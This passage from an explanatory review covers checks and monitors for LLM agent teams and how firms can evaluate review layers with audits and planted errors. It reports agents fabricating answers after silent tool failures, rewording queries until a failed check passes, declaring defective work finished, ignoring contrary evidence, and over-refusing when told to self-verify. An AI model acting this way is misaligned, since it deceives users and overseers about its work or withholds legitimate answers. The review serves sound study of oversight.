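| Safety lead | 79 | 23 | 38 | 16 | −1 |
| Document and lead | 84 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 11 |

The document and the safety lead together were the most reliable combination, and they seem to work in different ways. In the mediation analysis, more testing and more finding and fixing of problems accounted for 76% of the average gain from the lead but only 6% of the gain from the document. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made agents more cautious when they wrote their own parts.

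Caution alone can raise this safety score. A program that treats every patient, at $4,000 each, catches every case of sepsis. In 31% of the sepsis runs, the program caught every case, but the safety score doesn't measure how many healthy patients it treated. A higher score may therefore reflect only a lower threshold for treatment. Because a missed case is fatal, a hospital might still want that change, but it would also need to consider the cost.

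The safety lead helped the news recommender much less, adding an average of 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The document added 5.3 points and the two together added 8.5, while using a single agent added 12.4. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise the team's score above the single agent's.

All of these teams ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Shen and colleagues also tried models from other companies and found smaller gaps, though the single agents in those tests had lower ethics scores to begin with.

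In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from three companies in a different situation, where each agent worked for its own user. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. When they placed a group food order, it helped to stop them from ordering until they had read their messages. The second remedy deals with agents that haven't looked at the evidence, a problem a leader might not solve.

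### Evidence that nobody used

The sepsis experiment tested agents on one artificial task. Wang and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks by examining 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly answering questions that required research. They had Claude read each run from start to finish, identify the earliest fault that led to the failure, and look for evidence against that diagnosis.

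In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of them. In 41 runs, the evidence reached an agent but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These two groups make up 88% of the runs with contrary evidence and roughly correspond to the two forms of diffusion, failing to notice a problem and failing to act on it.

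An agent, tool or verifier flagged something wrong in 29 runs (31%). The agent that had made the error or its orchestrator did so in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in only three. Agents responded in 34 runs, including some without a clear flag, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief and later got stuck in the same way.

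Selection makes this result almost inevitable, as it did with Wu's incidents, so it doesn't prove that agents can't correct their mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and in each one they looked for a fault that had led to the failure. In 11 runs, Claude chose a later fault than the one human labellers had blamed, and in most of these the agents had repaired the earlier error. So agents do sometimes repair their errors, but the study can't be used to tell how often their checks succeed.

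The evidence may also have been easier to recognise afterwards. Claude could read the whole run, while an agent partway through had to pick out one contradictory sentence without knowing that the run would fail. No human in the study checked how often Claude was right about the evidence. Wang and colleagues could compare Claude's choice of where the error began with the human labellers' choice in 88 runs. The choices were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs, although Claude and the labellers were answering slightly different questions.

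### When verification is the recorded failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a widely used list of 14 ways these systems fail. Two of them directly concern checking. In one, an agent does little or no verification, and in the other, it verifies the work but reaches the wrong verdict. Together, these made up 13.5% of the failures recorded in a first set of more than 200 runs and 17.3% in a later set of 1,642.

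For example, ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company, wrote a chess program that passed every review but accepted illegal moves. This happened because the verifier checked things like whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

The percentages understate how often verifiers miss errors. When a verifier misses an error from an earlier stage, Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to that stage. Their percentages are also shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, and one run can have several failures. Wang and colleagues applied the same list to their 95 runs and found missing or incomplete verification in 44 runs (46%) and incorrect verification in the same number. They recorded about 2.9 failures per run, so these two types made up roughly 32% of all failures, still about twice the share that Cemri and colleagues found.

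*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) made a similar comparison that includes successful runs, applying the list to agents carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for a second model, and 94% and 50% for a third. The association is partly true by definition, since an agent that approves a wrong final answer has verified it incorrectly. But the successful runs show that incorrect verification doesn't always ruin the result.

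Cemri and colleagues found that systems with a dedicated verifier generally had fewer failures than those without one. When they gave ChatDev an extra check on whether the program did what the user wanted, which the existing code reviews had not covered, its success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

### Whether the assignment is at fault

An agent that works only on its own part is doing what it was told. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites a colleague's code whenever it disagrees could cause worse problems. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that bypass the intended workflow by helping each other, even though each action is permitted. If an agent at the firm corrected another's figures without telling anyone, it might also skip the review meant for those figures. On this view, the coders behaved properly, and the fault lies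 with whoever forgot to assign responsibility for the safety of the whole system.

The sepsis task supports this view, since the same models did much better when one of them was the safety lead. Cemri and colleagues found that clearer descriptions of the agents' roles raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, with the same model and the same user requests. In 10 of the 95 failed runs, some agents also received the wrong job because a manager passed on a garbled or substituted question, and those agents never saw the real one.

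But in these cases the manager was an AI agent too. In the sepsis experiment, it received both goals and divided the work itself. A user who gave the same request to one agent and to a team would have received a much worse program from the Mythos Preview team than from the single agent. All eight coders had followed their instructions, but that would not have helped the user. The researchers are partly to blame, because they gave the basic team's coders no direct way to tell the manager or each other about a problem.

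Better instructions don't always help either. When the coders' assignment explicitly included the safety of the whole system, the team still didn't reliably match a single agent. Each coder may have expected the others to handle safety, as people do when they share a checking job. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a word-guessing game with a new word every day, and it used a small fixed list. It did the same thing after they explicitly told it not to use a fixed list.

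*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can also make less effort when they expect to work with others. The tests had no live messages between agents, but if the result holds in working teams, dividing tasks more carefully won't remove the whole effect.

The firm's most practical response is to make one agent responsible for the finished report and allow that agent to change any part of it. The sepsis results suggest that this works better than asking everyone to be careful, but the news results suggest that the firm should test it on its own reports before relying on it.

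## Checks that make failures visible

Some added checks make errors easier to see. In several 2026 experiments, a check reduced the number of wrong outputs that looked right, and in some it also helped agents get more answers right. Most of these experiments involved tools that fail while appearing to work, as when the report-writing firm's database returns half of a client's transactions with no error message.

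### Comparing answers with what the tools returned

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four AI agents on 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases and fetching web data, with one of the tools made to fail. Across 2,100 runs with a failed tool, the agents reached the right answer in 45.6%. In 37.1% they reported that they couldn't get the data or gave no result. In the other 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the researchers call fabrication.

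The agents handled obvious failures fairly well. They fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs when they were denied access to a file, but in 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the full table came to $48,750. To confirm that the returned content caused the difference, the researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

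Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Once an error had appeared, a second model could send the agent advice after each step. The agent's final answer also had to get through four checks, three of them in ordinary code:

1. The code picks out the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool's output.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result, and the code tries again.
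3. For totals, averages and counts, the code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved. It does this before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. For the remaining answers, the monitoring model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

An objection sends the answer back with instructions, and the agent may revise it once.

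| | No monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Failed openly | 37.1% | 33.0% |

The agents' failures fell by about a fifth overall and their fabrications by more than a third, so the share of failures that were silent dropped from 32% to 25%.

It is harder to say how much of this the code achieved, because no version used the code alone. The monitoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is stronger than any of the four agents, and its help might explain why the two weakest agents improved most, one of them going from 19% correct to 39%. Without the fourth check, the agents were still correct in 54.7% of runs and fabricated in 13.4%, but the stronger model was apparently still advising them.

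An early version of the monitor only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model may have had some ability to tell them apart. Without a monitor, correct answers outnumbered fabrications by more than two to one, so if the mix was similar, the model vetoed fabrications at about three times the rate of correct answers. But correct answers were so common that it still rejected too many of them for the vetoes to be of much use.

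Step-by-step reasoning also made failures more visible here. When the researchers removed it, correct answers stayed at about 45.5% while fabrications rose by 8.3 points, to 25.6%. With reasoning, agents sometimes reported that a result looked incomplete. But Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning can weaken the warning signs in a model's answer probabilities.

The monitor helped least with the most dangerous fault, partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It started advising only after an error message, and in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault it never acted. The code couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. Catching this kind of error requires evidence that didn't come with the tool's answer.

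### Evidence, permission and enforcement

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested a way to get that evidence. They sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs (services that other programs query for data), and 11 of them failed silently at least once. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

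In the main experiment, seven open-weight models had to find out how many of 400 records met two or three conditions. A faulty API returned a plausible wrong number, and repeating the query gave the same number again. The harness tested each count with extra queries. For any conditions A and B, a working API must satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose there are 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. The queries should return 90 for the samples that passed, 30 for those that didn't, and 120 for all samples. An API that ignores the quality-control condition returns 120 for all three. The first two counts then don't add up to the third, so the harness detects an error, although it can't determine the right count. It repeats the test for each condition in the query.

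The researchers varied what happened after a count failed this test:

| Response to a failed test | Wrong answers | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warning, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% to 4% |

The models had noticed the warning but gave the number anyway. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to decline made a large difference only when the models also had the evidence. With the same permission but only a general caution that APIs can be wrong, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

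In the last row, the harness enforces the result of the test. It repeats a failed query once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the response and sends the model a message that the number could not be verified. It accepts a final count only from a query that passed, and after two rejected answers it reports that the count cannot be determined. Removing the number mattered, because when the harness left the failed count visible but still refused to accept it, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and 24.8% for one model. Agents often reworded the query until a different count passed, then reported that one. Revising a draft until a judge approves it has the same weakness.

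Enforcing a judge's verdicts achieves little if the judge lacks evidence. Dip and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the responses without seeing the extra queries. When its verdicts were only advice, 71.7% of answers were wrong, and when the harness enforced them, 70.8% were wrong. When the judge could see the extra queries, 71.2% of answers were wrong with verdicts as advice and 6.1% with verdicts enforced.

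More capable models had the same problem. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs, but in at most 1.4% when the harness withheld failed counts. When the researchers told these models to run the test themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong, but accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models had become far more likely to refuse everything.

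Other experiments support giving a model an acceptable alternative to answering. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that always returned unusable results. The model made up a value, passed on a corrupted one or invented a reason for declining in 14.1% of cases. Telling it to verify the result reduced the rate to 6.5%, and requiring it to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer reduced the rate to 0.9%. However, a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly, because the benchmark contained no working tools.

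Warnings can be enough when they tell an agent what else to do. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) attached non-binding warnings to suspicious results, and the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared in another test that removed the list of alternative tools from the warnings. Agents in that experiment often had another way to get the data, but those querying the faulty catalogue had no reliable source, so declining was sensible. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment also had a way to act, with permission to change any file, and could repair problems directly.

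The successful checks therefore all used evidence from outside the model's own text, changed what happened next, and could return a verdict of "cannot be determined". Outside evidence may not always be essential. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a model read the last few messages of simulated customer-service conversations, without access to the shop's database, and withhold tasks that seemed incomplete. It rejected 83 of 137 failed tasks and 16 of 92 successful ones. The share of all runs that ended with a wrong result accepted as complete fell from 57.2% to 21.0%. The error rate stayed the same because the check ran after the agent had finished and could not reverse actions such as refunds.

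On airline tasks, the same kind of verifier again rejected 61% of failures, but also 41% of successes. Discriminability (d′) was about 1.2 for the shop and 0.5 for the airline. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found similarly low discriminability when judges read transcripts to detect agents' false claims of having completed a task. No judge scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 0.65 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages. Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of failure, probably including conversations that visibly broke off, which a reader without the database can spot much more easily than a confident false claim.

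### Measuring a part before declaring it finished

An agent can also finish without using good evidence that is available to it. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this in computer-aided design, where geometry software can measure the product exactly. Four models wrote code for 13 mechanical parts, such as washers, brackets and stepped shafts, with three attempts per part in each of three conditions.

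In the single-shot condition, the model wrote the code once and reported whether it was finished. In the second condition, the harness ran the code and returned measurements of the part, and the model could then revise the code. The harness did not accept a claim that the work was finished until the model had received measurements of its final version. The third condition divided the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, all using the same model, and the checker received the same kind of measurements. A silent failure was a valid part that the system claimed was finished but that didn't meet the specification.

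| Condition | Correct parts | Visible failures | Silent failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-shot | 100 | 34 | 22 |
| Measure, then claim | 121 | 30 | 5 |
| Planner, coder and checker | 96 | 56 | 4 |

Each row covers 156 attempts. The measuring loop reduced failures from 56 to 35 and made most of the remaining ones visible. The three-role pipeline failed slightly more often than the single-shot models, mainly because its coder more often wrote code that produced no valid part. Its silent failures were still rare, so the pipeline made failures easier to see but did not reduce them.

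Rodrigues and colleagues then ran an ablation of the second condition to isolate the effect of the rule about claims. The models received the same measurements, but the harness accepted a claim that came with new, unmeasured code, so a model could alter the part and declare it finished in the same message. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of completion claims that were right fell from 96% to 68%. 64.1% of parts were correct, the same as in the single-shot condition, so making measurements available had not by itself produced more correct parts.

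The evidence is stronger for the accuracy of claims than for the number of silent failures. The difference between 5 and 14 silent failures narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and one of the four models had two under the stricter rule and none under the looser one. The researchers also ran two of the models in the looser condition three months later, so something else could have changed.

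The stricter rule requires a model to receive the measurements, but not to act on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose hole should have been 30 mm long but stopped at 15 mm. The measurements showed this, and the model wrote in its final message that the hole was half the required length, but still declared the part finished, with a stated confidence of 0.60. A harness that compared the measurements with the specification could have blocked that claim, but someone would first have to write each requirement in a form that code can check.

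### Costs and blind spots

Withholding doubtful answers means giving fewer answers. In the faulty runs of the API experiment, withholding cut correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, while accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 tasks hit a fault. The published rates imply these results:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | about 680 | about 220 | about 100 |
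| Withholding | about 640 | about 20 | about 330 |

The check removes 200 wrong answers and about 35 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. A firm that sends reports to clients would easily meet that condition, but it would also need someone to deal with roughly 230 more unanswered tasks.

A block can also lead to a right answer if it tells the agent what to fix. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs. The harness rejected any request that used a parameter missing from the API's published list. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and right answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, mostly because agents could correct the parameter name and try again.

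False alarms can come from code as well as from models. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes rules that read an airline's database to block bookings, cancellations and other changes that its policy forbade. With these rules, an older OpenAI model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The overall improvement concealed a baggage rule that was almost always wrong. When the researchers audited the individual rules, they found that this one had been right in only 2 of its 42 blocks, while the cancellation rule had been right in all 161. In an online shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes, a similar set of rules brought no improvement.

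With Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 points less often but was also correct 5.7 points less often. The code that recalculated totals had misread some tasks and vetoed correct answers. In the design study, the checker held back 11 correct parts, and the three-role pipeline claimed to be finished in only 57% of attempts, compared with 81% for the measuring loop.

Checking also takes computing time. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run of about 11 agent steps. The count test itself needed no extra model calls, but a faulty run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as much text, because agents tried more queries. The measuring loop used four to five times as much text as a single attempt.

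A more basic limit is that mechanical checks cannot detect some errors. If an API consistently matches the wrong records, its counts can still add up. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the design of their checks, and ran 216 tests on the harness without a model. They also tested a version that tried to recover the right count another way instead of withholding the count.

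| | Correct | Wrong | Cannot be determined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withholding | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

All 53 wrong answers in the second row came from faults that kept the counts consistent. Automatic repair produced more correct answers, but 49 of its repairs were wrong and were still labeled as verified by the harness. On the faults it was designed for, the same repair had been wrong only 3% of the time, so a reviewer would have good reason to trust that label.

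Measurements can't resolve an ambiguous specification either. One design task asked for an L-shaped bracket, and the wording allowed two readings of the base's depth. That task accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures. Without it, the three conditions had 16, 2 and 0 silent failures in 144 attempts each, so the main result holds. However, some of the parts counted as wrong may have been reasonable interpretations of the specification.

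The first version of the design researchers' own grader also missed failures. It checked the width of a hole but not always its depth, so it passed a plate whose holes didn't go all the way through. When the researchers tightened the checks and regraded 519 attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. The tighter checks exposed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set.

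## How an evaluator can tell

When a firm adds a review layer and its error log gets shorter, either the drafts have improved or the checks are catching less. Software teams had the same problem when they inspected documents for defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) discusses a rule that compares each inspection with the historical average. An unusually high count suggests a poor document and an unusually low count suggests a poor inspection, but an excellent document also produces a low count. Setting upper and lower limits can make things worse, because it tempts inspectors to find a number of defects within those limits regardless of the document's quality.

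To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the layer, collected the same way with and without the layer.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose the report-writing firm wants to know whether to have an LLM judge check its reports before a person signs them off. It randomly assigns 2,000 requests to the current version, which has only the person, and 2,000 to the version with the judge added. Random assignment matters because if the firm tried the judge only on simple accounts, fewer errors would get through whether or not the judge helped.

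The firm should assign reviewers at random too, and let them work in one version for a few weeks before it starts counting, since people take time to start relying on a check. It also needs more than two or three reviewers in each version, or the result may just reflect differences between individual reviewers.

Next, the firm needs to determine which reports are wrong. Adjudicators should check each report against the client's own records, without seeing the judge's verdict, the reviewer's decision or which version produced the report. The judge's verdicts can't serve as ground truth, especially when a model has revised the drafts until the judge approved them.

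An oversight layer's measured benefit can change if the layer has even slightly influenced the ground truth. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. Twelve experts scored the videos before and after seeing the AI's scores. Measured against correct scores set by a researcher who had consulted the AI's commentary, the AI's help reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points. Measured against four standards based only on the experts' unaided scores, the reduction was 0.05 to 0.10 points. Those standards may understate the AI's benefit, because the unaided scores were compared with standards derived from them.

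In each version, the firm's adjudicators check every draft that anyone flagged and a random sample of 400 approved reports. They also confirm that 100 extra drafts per version are correct, and the firm then plants one error in each. It might use 20 each of wrong totals, missing facts, outdated figures, contradictions and unsuitable advice. Someone outside the review keeps a list of the planted errors and makes sure that none of these drafts reaches a client.

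| | Person only | Judge, then person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary drafts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged and wrong | 120 | 80 |
| Flagged but right | 90 | 36 |
| Approved | 1,790 | 1,884 |
| Wrong reports among 400 audited approvals | 18 | 25 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 61 | 41 |

In the person-only version, 4.5% of the audited approvals were wrong. At that rate, the 1,790 approved reports contain about 81 escaped errors. With the 120 that the reviewer caught, this makes about 201 wrong drafts. The same steps for the other version give these estimates:

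| | Person only | Judge, then person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| False alarms, as a share of right drafts | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Escaped errors | 81 | 118 |

The log is a third shorter even though the drafts are no better. If the second audit had found five wrong reports instead of 25, the same log would have meant about 24 escaped errors, an error rate of 5.2%, and a detection rate of 77%, and the firm would have had good reason to keep the judge.

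Detection and false alarms both fell while d′ hardly changed (from 1.9 to 1.8), so the reviewers mostly became more willing to approve. The firm should also record which layer raised each flag. If the judge raised 50 of the 80 correct flags, the person caught only 30 of the 148 remaining errors, or about 20%. By the break-even formula for adding a judge, the person would have had to catch about 47% of them.

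*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity that connects these quantities. If e is the error rate, s the detection rate and b the share of drafts flagged, then

share of approved reports that are wrong = e(1−s)/(1−b).

For the person-only version, the error rate among approved reports is 0.1 × 0.4/0.895, or about 4.5%. Once e and b are fixed, the detection rate determines this error rate, so an improvement in both is only one piece of evidence. The benefit of better detection also depends on e. Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would remove about 1.1 wrong reports per 100 approved here, but only a tenth as many if 1% of drafts were wrong.

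### How many errors to plant and reports to audit

The firm planted 100 errors in each version because of a standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁−p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 60% and 40%, n is 97. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 390 errors, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

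The firm in the example has good evidence that detection fell for the kinds of error it planted, but only weak direct evidence that more wrong reports went out. The difference between 61 and 41 planted errors caught would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005), but the difference between 18 and 25 wrong reports found in the audit easily could. To detect a difference of that size reliably, the firm would have to audit about 2,600 approvals from each version, more than either version produced.

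Twenty errors of each kind are too few to compare the versions on each kind, but enough to reveal a kind that reviewers usually miss. If reviewers miss all 20 errors of one kind, their detection rate for it is probably below 14%. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) shows why the planted errors need to vary. Researchers asked a model to check information extracted from ten sources. The model caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four random passages. It missed every entry that the researchers had moved to the wrong column or row, and cited page numbers to support those entries. An evaluator who had planted only wrong dates would not have discovered the problem with misplaced entries.

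Many published comparisons use too few errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer caught 27% (about 31) of 115 errors planted in scientific papers, one per paper, compared with 21% (about 24) for the next-best system. Both systems reviewed the same papers, so comparing their results paper by paper could be more precise than treating them as independent samples, which makes the gap only about one standard error.

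Repeated verdicts on the same error add less evidence than verdicts on different errors. If ten reviewers each see the same ten planted errors, the firm has 100 verdicts but only ten errors, some of which may happen to be easy to catch. Alharbi allowed for this in the study of AI reviewers by grouping verdicts on the same planted error in the statistical analysis.

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen approved reports finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, so up to about 100 of every 10,000 approved reports could still be wrong. The limit comes from the chance that 300 random reports contain no errors, which is (1−p)³⁰⁰ if a share p of approved reports is wrong. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For any audit this large that finds no errors, dividing three by the number of reports audited gives approximately the same limit.

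That limit assumes the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.7%. The sample must also be random. Checking the reports the judge was unsure about is a good way to find errors, but it can't show how many there are among the reports the judge approved confidently.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of errors from what two reviewers find. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

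Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors. Another reviewer, working separately, finds 50, including 30 of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer has found half of the errors that the first found. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, there must be 100:

total = 60 × 50/30 = 100.

Together the two reviewers have found 80, so about 20 remain. With numbers this small, the estimate could be off by about 16 either way through chance alone.

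The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that no error is easier to find than another. Suppose there are 50 more errors that neither reviewer can see. The counts would be the same, but the true total would be 150, and 70 errors would remain instead of 20.

The problem is worse for AI judges that share blind spots. If two judges each find 60 errors and 58 are the same, the formula gives a total of 62, which is how many they have found between them. The firm would conclude that no errors were left, when both judges may have missed the same ones. But if reviewers specialise, with one checking figures and the other checking advice, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be too high.

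Briand and colleagues compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in software requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. But no version can count errors that none of the reviewers could detect, so a firm should usually treat the result as a minimum.

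Capture–recapture also requires a record of which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method that doesn't need a record of which defects the inspectors found in common. But the method needs data from several inspected items, and it should be less precise because it uses less information.

Error seeding in software testing uses similar arithmetic, with planted bugs in place of marked animals. In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known errors in programs to train and motivate programmers and to counter their overconfidence. He took the idea from an air-defence system that put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep its operators alert. Harlan Mills of IBM later used seeding to estimate how many bugs remained.

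If testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs, they seem to find 80% of bugs. If they also find 120 natural bugs, the program probably had 150 to begin with, and 30 remain. This estimate is right only if natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If testers find natural bugs only half as often as planted ones, the program had 300 natural bugs and 180 remain.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

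Airports have long dealt with this problem. Many countries require a system that projects images of guns, bombs and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. It keeps screeners in practice and gives them feedback, and airports use the detection rates to decide who needs more training.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. The ratings suggest that 34% of the images looked wrong. In some, the object seemed to pass through another item, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

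Unrealistic images of bags tended to show threats that were easier to see, so the 88% may overstate how well screeners would detect a real weapon. Screeners could also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. However, screeners at work may notice fewer flaws than the participants, who were looking for them after an hour of instruction. When first asked for an overall impression, the participants rated only 14% of the images as artificial.

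The errors Dong and colleagues planted may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. They changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, then dropped 8 of the 34 altered scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The remaining 26 make a fairer test, but reviewers may not be able to recognise every natural error. Experts also caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

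The AI had also made six larger mistakes of its own, which the researchers left out of this analysis. Verdicts from 12 experts on those six mistakes would have given 72 data points for a rough comparison between natural and planted errors. The report-writing firm could make the same comparison with its own data. In the worked example, reviewers in the person-only version caught 61% of planted errors and an estimated 60% of natural ones, and the similar rates are reassuring. If they had caught 90% of planted errors, the firm would know that its planted errors were too easy to catch.

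A firm can make planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes from its own past reports. This still leaves out kinds of mistakes that nobody has noticed, which is one reason to audit approved reports as well.

### Whether planting changes what reviewers do

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

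Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people are much more willing to say nothing is there when targets are rare, but that rarity has no consistent effect on their ability to tell whether a target is present. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in this willingness, so selective publication may have exaggerated the effect.

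Planting errors makes errors more common, which may raise the detection rate an evaluator is trying to measure. In the worked example, 100 planted errors raise the share of wrong drafts from 10% to about 14%, which probably matters little. If only 1% of drafts were wrong to begin with, the same 100 would raise the share to almost 6%, and reviewers would see errors nearly six times as often.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a known target and gave feedback after each. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare.

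When the researchers planted the same letter in all the extra displays, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a further experiment with eye tracking, students tended to look first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often. If the report-writing firm plants only wrong totals, its reviewers may get better at checking totals, and the measured detection rate will be a poor guide to how well they catch unsuitable advice.

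Detection can also rise because people raise the alarm more readily. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used simulated images to compare two ways of screening for cancer. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person did the first reading, and the researchers used the time saved to add images with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the test with the most realistic images, this second method led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell images with a target from those without. Only 14 people did the first readings, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

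Even so, planting may be one of the few things that help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including a second searcher and forced delays. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

Feedback on ordinary work may have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people received feedback on every item, perhaps because almost all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. The firm should probably tell reviewers when they miss a planted error, but not every time they approve something correctly.

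The firm has two sensible options. It can plant errors so rarely that reviewers' habits hardly change, but at one per 200 drafts, it would need 20,000 drafts to plant 100. Or it can keep planting them indefinitely, as airports do. Any improvement in vigilance then lasts as long as the planting does, so the measured rate describes how reviewers actually work, at least for the kinds of error the firm plants.

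### Breaking the system on purpose

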